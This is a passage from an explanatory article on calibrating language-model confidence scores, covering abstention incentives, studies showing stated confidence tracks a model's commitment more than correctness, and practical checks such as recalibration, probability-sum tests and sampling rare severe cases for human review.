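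The wording of the incentive may explain some of the disagreement between these studies, as models may respond more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for being wrong. Zong and colleagues offered 0.4 points for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Their prompt, which also asked for confidence and included some principles about honesty, reduced the share of questions that GPT-5 mini answered from 97% to 56%. The error rate among its answers fell from 53% to 36%. Selecting the same number of the model's most confident answers gave a slightly lower error rate of 32%, but the prompt did better than this method for the other two models they tested.

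A model's decision to answer isn't independent evidence that its stated confidence is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked eight models to answer a question, state their confidence and later choose whether to show the answer to a user. Stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by 0.16 in AUROC on average. Option-token probabilities showed no reliable difference between the two.

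For the four models that answered without written reasoning, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its AUROC for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance. In reasoning models, too, the remainder predicted commitment better than correctness. However, their token probabilities were less useful, and predicted correctness worse than stated confidence did in four of seven comparisons.

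It therefore makes sense to let a model add cases to the review queue but not remove any. The software can apply the threshold, using confidence scores that the team has checked against labelled cases. People should also review a random sample of the cases that neither the model nor the threshold flagged, since otherwise nobody would notice confident errors.

### Checks before relying on a threshold

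**The team should recalibrate with the number of options in use.** This means collecting labelled cases with the same labels, prompt and kind of material, then refitting the correction and the threshold. Li, Miao and colleagues used 100 labelled pairs for each new task and set the threshold by a cautious estimate of accuracy instead of the measured figure. In their simulations, the cautious estimate cut the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%. Their tasks had two options, and separate thresholds for five labels would take more data. Small samples also leave accuracy uncertain. If 60 of 100 cases clear the threshold and 57 of those are right, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 98%. Recalibration can't fix a confidence score that barely separates right answers from wrong ones. Jev and the other language models were close to chance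 on prose with no reference answer, but their confidence was still high.

Every calibration figure should come with K, the number of answer options, which takes almost no effort to report. Readers also need to know where the confidence came from and whether the figure covers only the top answer. For rating scales, reporting how many values the model used also helps. Two figures with the same K may still not be comparable, because the labels can suggest different things, as on the two seven-point scales.

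**Overseers can test whether the probabilities of rival labels sum to 1.** This needs no labelled data, but the model has to rate each label in a separate prompt, so five labels take five calls instead of one. A total well above 1 shows that the ratings are inflated, which DINCO tries to correct. The test is useless if the software has already rescaled the probabilities to sum to 1, and it can miss serious errors. In the cost example, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 sum to 1, but the probability of a severe problem is a third of what it should be.

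**Teams should keep labelled cases of the rare classes.** If one output in 1,000 is severe, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none, and finding 100 severe cases would take about 100,000 labels. A team needs fewer labels if it labels every output to which the model gives a noticeable probability of "severe", plus a random share of the rest. If that share is 1 in 100, each severe case found in it has to count as 100 when the team estimates how often the model is right. These few cases make the estimate noisy, but leaving them out would hide the severe outputs that the model rates as safe. Even a system that catches all 100 severe cases in a test could still miss up to about 3% of severe outputs, and new kinds of severe output may not resemble the old ones.
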